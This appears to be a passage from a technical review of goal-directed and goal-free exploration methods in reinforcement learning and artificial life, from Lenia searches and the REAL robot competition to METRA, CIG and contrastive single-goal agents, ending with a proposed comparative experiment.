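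A single discovery can also be evidence, even without a measure of coverage. Etcheverry and colleagues continued one search to 15,000 runs and found patterns that emit other patterns, which the original work on Lenia had left open as a possibility. The search also rediscovered many of the kinds of patterns that people had found by hand, which is a useful check because the search did not have a catalogue of them.

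### Larger worlds and outside judges

Michel, Cvjetko and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Flow-Lenia Universes with a Curiosity-driven AI Scientist*, extended goal exploration from single patterns to worlds where many patterns interact. They used Flow-Lenia, a version of Lenia in which the total amount of matter stays constant and different parts of the grid can follow different rule settings. Their goals describe a whole simulation, such as how far a computer can compress it or how matter is spread at different scales.

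They then reran settings from their archive at six grid sizes and seven durations. Some of the larger worlds developed forms of organisation that had no counterpart at the original size. Achievable outcomes therefore depend on the simulation's size and duration, and even a complete map at one size would leave out some of what the same rules can produce at another.

A search can use a model trained on outside data instead of training its own features. *Automating the Search for Artificial Life with Foundation Models* (Kumar, Lu and colleagues, 2024) uses a vision-language model, which can give similar codes to an image and a matching description, to evaluate videos of simulations. The system, ASAL (Automated Search for Artificial Life), can look for a simulation that matches a description, one that keeps producing new images over time, or a set of simulations that differ from one another.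 It found new lifeforms in Lenia and in Boids, a simulation of flocking.

*Guiding Evolution of Artificial Life Using Vision-Language Models* (2025) builds on ASAL. In ASAL's targeted search, a user describes what to look for. The later system uses foundation models to direct the search through Lenia, to find patterns that keep developing in new ways.

Features from an outside model don't depend on what the search finds first, so they can't settle too early as the single VAE's did. But they have their own biases. A model trained on captioned photographs may distinguish a worm from a jellyfish better than two textures for which people have no words. If the same model both guides the search and scores the results, the search can again look diverse by its own measure. A description can also describe a pattern that no setting of Lenia produces, and then the search can at best return the closest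 match.

### A robot competition with hidden goals

Someone other than the agent's designers can also choose a sample of goals and keep it secret until exploration ends. The REAL competition (Robot open-Ended Autonomous Learning) tests simulated robots this way. *REAL-2019* (Cartoni, Mannella and colleagues, 2020) describes the first edition, which ran for six months and had 75 subscribers and six finalists.

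According to the rules in AIcrowd's *NeurIPS 2019*, a robot arm with a gripper and a camera first explores a table, a shelf and some kitchen objects without reward. It then receives images of the objects in new arrangements and has a short time to reproduce each arrangement. Some tasks involve only the table, some also the shelf, and some allow objects to lie in any orientation. Entrants cannot use the scoring function, or any variant of it, as a reward during exploration. In the first round, they can use ready-made programs to recognise objects, but in the second the robot must learn to recognise them itself.

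Scores in the first round were poor. The organisers report in *round 1 completed* that the best score, 0.235, came from controllers that stood still. Random movements scored about 0.100, because they often pushed objects away from where they should have been. One team that used neither approach reached 0.134, but only after the deadline. An entrant wrote that the task was hard even with the correct outlines of the objects, which the second round no longer provided. The highest score on AIcrowd's competition page is 0.242, slightly higher than the score for standing still.

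### What the later editions measured

The 2020 edition was simpler because entrants could leave the gripper unused, and the first round provided the objects' positions and a ready-made pushing movement. In posts on AIcrowd, the organisers name only two entrants with valid submissions in that round. ICDL 2022's *REAL Competition* announced a third edition, REAL 2021.

The posts also define unfair help. A robot could not be rewarded for moving its gripper closer to the cube, since this would reveal that the cube mattered in the test. It could be rewarded for events it had failed to predict, because that reward would suit any task. The organisers allowed a VAE for the same reason, even though its codes usually reflect the cube's position. These rules kept the entrants' features separate from the test's, which the Lenia measure did only partly.

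Cartoni, Montella and colleagues (2020) describe the organisers' own robot in *An open-ended learning architecture to face the REAL 2020 simulated robot competition*. It explores for 15 million time steps, or about 21 hours, and carries out 15,000 random actions. After each action, the arm moves out of the camera's view, and the robot stores the action with the images from before and after. The objects are put back only if they fall off the table.

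A VAE then compresses each image into a code, and a planner looks for a chain of stored actions that leads from the current image to the goal image. Two images almost never have identical codes, so the planner treats them as the same situation if their codes differ by less than a threshold. It starts with a strict threshold and relaxes it until it finds a plan. The robot carries out the first action and plans again.

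The score for each object is e^(−cd), where d is its final distance from the goal position and c is set so that an object 10 cm away scores 0.25. An object 5 cm away scores 0.5, and one 30 cm away scores 0.016. The table shows average scores over 50 goals with a single object, where 1 is perfect. The last column shows scores with an added network that predicts which actions will move something, so the robot wastes fewer attempts.

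| What the robot receives and controls | Random actions | Planner | Planner with prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object position, ready-made push | 0.021 | 0.216 | not tested |
| Images, ready-made push | 0.021 | 0.222 | 0.234 |
| Images, joint angles | 0.038 | 0.139 | 0.149 |

The robot did about as well with images as with the true position. The comparison does not include a robot that stands still, which is a notable gap after the first edition. An object that starts 10 cm from its goal earns 0.25 even if the robot does nothing, so some of the planner's score may come from objects it left alone.

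More exploration hardly helped. With the prediction network, the share of actions that moved the object rose from one in six to about half by the end of exploration, but scores increased only slightly. Most of the performance came from the first 2,000 actions, and scores levelled off after about 8,000. With two objects, the planner scored 0.095 out of 2, and random actions scored 0.060.

The robot could also fail a hidden goal either because the goal was impossible for it or because it hadn't learned how to achieve it. The ready-made push can't reach the shelf, so only 25 of the 50 goals were achievable with it. If the other 25 earned nothing, a score of 0.222 would mean an average of 0.444 on the achievable ones, equivalent to missing each by 5.9 cm. When the robot controlled its joints directly, it could reach the shelf and learned to knock the cube down onto the table. It never found an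 action that put the cube on the shelf, and we can't tell from its score whether such an action was impossible for it or just rare.

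## Does an agent need to choose its own goals in order to explore?

The robot in the REAL experiments explored with random actions, and the organisers gave it goals only afterwards. Agents that explore better than this also don't need to choose their own goals. Some pursue a single goal picked by a person, some learn to travel far in many directions, and some are rewarded for gathering information. If these agents find as many outcomes as an agent that picks goal images, and can repeat them on request, there is little reason to generate and filter goal images.

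### One distant goal

Liu, Tang and Eysenbach (2024), in *A Single Goal is All You Need*, gave an agent one hard goal and had it pursue nothing else. They built on contrastive reinforcement learning, which trains two encoders. One turns a situation and an action into a code φ(s, a), and the other turns a later situation into a code ψ(s_f). Training takes a stored step, picks a situation from later in the same attempt, s_f⁽¹⁾, and mixes it with N − 1 situations from elsewhere. It then raises

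$$\log \frac{e^{\phi(s,a)^\top \psi(s_f^{(1)})}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N} e^{\phi(s,a)^\top \psi(s_f^{(j)})}}$$

so the encoders learn to pick out the true future, much as DISCERN's network picks a goal out of a line-up. After training, a high score φ(s, a)ᵀψ(g) means that action a makes the agent more likely than usual to end up at g.

The agent then repeats three steps:

1. It makes an attempt at the hard goal and stores what happened.
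2. It trains the encoders on its stored attempts.
3. It trains the policy to choose actions with high scores, using many stored situations as goals.

The hard goal determines only how the agent collects data. When Liu and colleagues also used the hard goal in the third step, performance fell. Even this agent practises on outcomes it has already achieved, as in hindsight relabelling.

In three simulated tasks, a robot arm had to put a lid on a box, move a block to another bin or push a peg into a hole. In a fourth, a point had to get through a spiral maze. Random actions never succeeded in 600,000 attempts at each arm task or 400,000 at the maze. The single-goal agent first succeeded after an average of 3,197 attempts with the lid, 9,329 with the block, 15,895 with the peg and 11,724 in the maze. In the arm tasks, the agent learned to move the hand around, then nudge the object, then pick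 it up before it first succeeded.

Liu and colleagues also trained the same algorithm on goals that people had laid out from easy to hard, and it did considerably worse on all four tasks. Other algorithms that received only the hard goal rarely reached it, even with a reward for partial progress. The agents appear to have received coordinates rather than images, since the published settings list small networks with two layers of 256 units and no image encoder.

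### Why a goal the agent has never reached can guide it

Liu and colleagues could not explain their result. Bastankhah, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL*, trace it to the codes. If φ(s, a) equals the average code of the situations that follow, then

$$\phi(s,a)^\top\psi(g) = (1-\gamma)\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t\,\psi(s_t)^\top\psi(g)\Big]$$

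The policy therefore acts as if every step earned a reward equal to the similarity between the current situation's code and the goal's.

At first, all the codes are nearly the same, so every place looks like the goal. Contrastive training increases the differences between codes but doesn't directly change what they have in common. Since each code has a fixed length of 1, the common part has to shrink as the differences grow. Suppose a code has a component of 0.8 along the goal's code and 0.6 at right angles to it. If an update raises the 0.6 to 0.8, the code's length becomes 1.13, and rescaling it to 1 reduces its similarity to the goal from 0.8 to 0.71. Places the agent has visited gradually stop looking like the goal, so unvisited places become more attractive. Once the agent finds the goal, training moves the codes for places on the successful route closer to the goal's code, and the agent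 starts to repeat that route.

Bastankhah and colleagues reproduced this behaviour without neural networks by storing a vector of 16 numbers, or code, for each state of a small world. When they instead stored a separate similarity for every pair of states, the agent needed about 100 times as many samples and ended with a low success rate, so the exploration depends on compact codes. The agent also made detours to a patch of floor that they had given the goal's code and avoided a room that they had given the opposite code. These are strong tests of the explanation, but Liu and colleagues' original algorithm did not fix the length of the codes, so the argument about shrinking may not fully apply to it.

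### What a single goal leaves out

Someone has to supply a goal that the agent can reach. When Liu and colleagues set an impossible goal in a maze, the agent headed for it, got stuck and explored little. In a version without networks by Bastankhah and colleagues, an agent whose goal was a random vector covered the whole maze and then wandered aimlessly. The results may differ because a network shares its weights across all situations, so training on visited places can also change the goal's code.

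The agent also neglects whatever doesn't help with its goal. Bastankhah and colleagues compared it with an agent that received an extra reward for novelty, using random network distillation (RND). RND trains one network to match the output of a second network, whose weights are random and fixed, and gives a reward where the match is poor, which is usually in unfamiliar situations. Both agents received coordinates in a four-room maze. The table shows the share of possible cells each agent visited.

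| Maze | Single goal | RND |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 90% | 82% |
| One room adds a random number to the observation | 36% | 91% |
| The agent can also move along an extra dimension that the goal doesn't require | 40% | 65% |

Ignoring the random number is clearly an advantage. But the agent fully controlled its position along the extra dimension, so it could have reached the cells it skipped there. Bastankhah and colleagues count skipping them as efficiency. That is right for an agent with one task, but an agent that is supposed to find out what it can do should have visited them.

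### Learning directions of travel

Park, Rybkin and Levine (2023), in *METRA*, replace goals with skills. At the start of each attempt, the agent draws a random vector z, and its policy π(a|s, z) acts on that vector until the attempt ends. An encoder φ turns each image into a short code, and a step from s to s′ earns

$$r = (\phi(s')-\phi(s))^\top z \quad\text{subject to}\quad \|\phi(s)-\phi(s')\| \le 1$$

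The rewards of one attempt add up to (φ(s_T) − φ(s₀))ᵀz, so the agent does best by moving its code as far as possible in the direction z. The limit keeps the distance between two codes from exceeding the number of steps between their situations.

Suppose a four-legged robot can change from any leg pose to any other in 10 steps but needs 200 steps to cross the floor. The codes for two poses at the same spot can be at most 10 units apart, while the codes for opposite ends of the floor can be up to 200 apart. If there are only two latent dimensions, training favours using them for the robot's position. An agent that seeks novelty can instead spend a very long time trying new combinations of joint angles, as the TAXONS search seems to have done with its ant.

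METRA can also reach a goal image g without training another policy. The agent sets z to point from φ(s) towards φ(g) and follows that skill.

Park and colleagues tested METRA on a four-legged robot, a humanoid and a kitchen using 64×64-pixel images, and on two other simulated robots using coordinates. It was the first method to learn, from images and without rewards, varied ways for the four-legged robot and the humanoid to move around. It also beat LEXA on all five goal-reaching tasks, over eight runs. The floors were coloured so that an image showed where the robot was, which made position easier for every method to learn.

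The preference for distant outcomes means that flipping a light switch contributes little to the reward, because the switch takes few steps to flip and its two settings therefore have similar codes. METRA also uses the shorter of the two travel times between a pair of situations. If a robot can knock a vase over in five steps but can never put it back, the codes for the upright and fallen vase must still lie within five units of each other.

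### Rewarding information directly

An agent can also explore without goals and afterwards train a goal-reaching policy on its recordings. LEXA's separate explorer already works without goals. Its reward for disagreement between networks, known as Plan2Explore, scores each step separately, so an imagined route that passes the same unfamiliar junction ten times gets the full reward ten times.

Joseph, Fechner and colleagues (2026), in *CIG*, subtract what the earlier steps of the route would already have revealed. Let K_jt measure how similarly the networks disagree at steps j and t, so that K_tt is the ordinary disagreement at step t. The reward is

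$$r_t = \log\big(K_{tt} + \sigma^2 d - \mathbf{k}^\top \tilde K^{-1}\mathbf{k}\big)$$

where σ²d is the estimated noise over d latent dimensions, **k** holds the values of K that link step t to earlier steps, and K̃ holds those among the earlier steps, with the noise added on its diagonal. Suppose two steps each have a disagreement of 1 and the noise is 0.1. If the networks disagree in unrelated ways, the bracket for the second step stays at 1.1. If they disagree in exactly the same way, it falls to 1.1 − 1/1.1, or 0.19.

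Joseph and colleagues compared this reward with six others on twelve tasks. All methods used 64-by-64-pixel images and the same kind of world model, with five runs each. Half the tasks were in grid worlds with locked doors and hidden keys, and the rest involved an ant in a maze or a robot arm with cubes, buttons and drawers. Five of the twelve were noisy versions, in which one of the agent's actions changed colours in the image at random.

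CIG had the best average score. In a chain of seven rooms, it found the target about ten times as often as Plan2Explore. In the noisy grid worlds, only CIG and Plan2Explore found the target more than a few times. But a method that seeks varied states found the target about twice as often as CIG in one noise-free maze, and Plan2Explore and RND covered a simple table-top scene faster than CIG.

The scores count how often the agent reached the target by chance, or how many maze cells and object arrangements it passed through. They don't show whether the agent could return to any of these on request.

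### The reply from goal-setting agents

As the networks learn what happens when a cabinet opens, the reward for opening it shrinks and the explorer turns to other things. By the end of training, its policy may no longer open the cabinet. Park and colleagues note that pure explorers may visit different parts of the world at different stages of training. This objection applies only to the explorer's own policy, because a second policy could still learn from the robot's recordings.

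How well the second policy learns depends on its training data. Bastankhah and colleagues trained their single-goal learner on recordings from two classical exploration algorithms, and it learned to reach the goal, but not consistently. When they used recordings from another single-goal agent instead, it reached the goal consistently. Data from goal-directed attempts may therefore be easier to learn from, though the experiments used tiny worlds.

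Supporters of self-chosen goals also argue that goals provide a curriculum. *Goal-Conditioned Agents that Learn Everything All at Once* (2026) describes pursuing diverse goals as a natural way to encourage exploration. Liu and colleagues found that a single goal worked better than a range of easier and harder ones, which seems to contradict this argument. But people had fixed that range in advance, and the agent drew from it evenly throughout training. A method such as SVGG, which adapts the choice of goals as the agent's success rate changes, might have done better.

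*Hyperspherical Contrastive Representations Unlock Planning and Exploration* (Park, Son and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence for intermediate goals. Its algorithm, C-Slerp, uses contrastive codes that lie on a sphere. It applies a learned rotation to account for the direction of time, then places waypoints along the arc between the current code and the goal's. It adjusts the number of waypoints to the task and pursues the furthest one that the policy seems able to reach. C-Slerp learned to build towers of up to eight cubes, while the same agent without waypoints made little progress on the eight-cube tower. C-Slerp also beat ordinary contrastive learning in two ant mazes with one fixed, distant goal.

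RND and another novelty method never built the eight-cube tower in a billion steps. This failure counts less against them because a designer supplied C-Slerp's final goals, including what to build. The result therefore supports choosing steps toward a known goal more than choosing goals freely.

*TLDR* (Bae, Park and Lee, 2024) is the closest rival to METRA that picks its own goals, and it uses the same idea of distance in time. It picks the visited state whose nearest neighbours are furthest away, goes there and then explores. AGME picks isolated outcomes by nearly the same rule, but uses pixel distance instead of steps. With coordinates as input, TLDR covered more ground than METRA, PEG and three novelty methods in five of six environments, and only METRA covered more in the sixth. TLDR was also the only method that reached a wide range of goals in two large ant mazes.

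With images, TLDR lost this advantage and learned more slowly than METRA and LEXA on the four-legged robot. In the kitchen, it interacted with all six objects during training but rarely achieved a particular result when asked to. Bae and colleagues suspect that the agent had trouble learning to reach goals from pixels, since it had already found the outcomes.

In DRAG, picking rarer goals added no benefit once the image model's representation had enough space for rare scenes, which is another reason to be cautious about crediting goal selection.

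### What a decisive test would hold fixed

The comparisons differ in how well they isolate the choice of goals.

| Comparison | Observations | What differed |
|---|---|---|
| Single goal and human-made range of goals | Apparently coordinates | Only the goals used to collect data |
| C-Slerp with and without waypoints | Coordinates | Only the waypoints |
| Single goal and RND | Coordinates | The reward and the learning algorithm |
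| METRA and LEXA | Images in three tasks, coordinates in two | The exploration method, the learning algorithm and the use of a world model |
| TLDR and METRA | Coordinates in six environments, images in two | The choice of goals, the explorer and the training of the policy |
| CIG and six other rewards | Images | The reward, plus any networks needed to compute it |

The comparison between a single goal and a range of goals is fair, but neither agent chose its own goals. The CIG comparison is also fair and uses images, but none of the agents in it pursued goals. METRA's lead over LEXA shows that an agent can do well from images without choosing goals, but it doesn't show that choosing goals held LEXA back.

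A decisive test would give every agent the same camera, world model, resets and number of actions, and vary only how the agents behave while collecting data. One agent would pursue images from its archive, and another would pursue a single photograph of a reachable scene. A third would follow METRA's directions, and a fourth would maximise CIG's reward. The experimenters would then train a separate goal-conditioned policy on each agent's recordings, using the same architecture and training procedure, and test every policy on the same hidden set of achievable images.

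The hidden outcomes should include quick changes such as a flipped light switch, which METRA tends to overlook, and outcomes far from the route to the photograph, which the single-goal agent has no reason to visit. Adding a screen of random pictures would reveal which agents waste time on it. The experimenters should also count how many hidden outcomes appear in each set of recordings, since a policy can fail because the agent never found an outcome or because the policy couldn't learn to repeat it. If CIG's recordings produced as good a policy as the archive's, the agent would not need to choose goals while exploring, although its policy would still have to practise on goals taken from the recordings.
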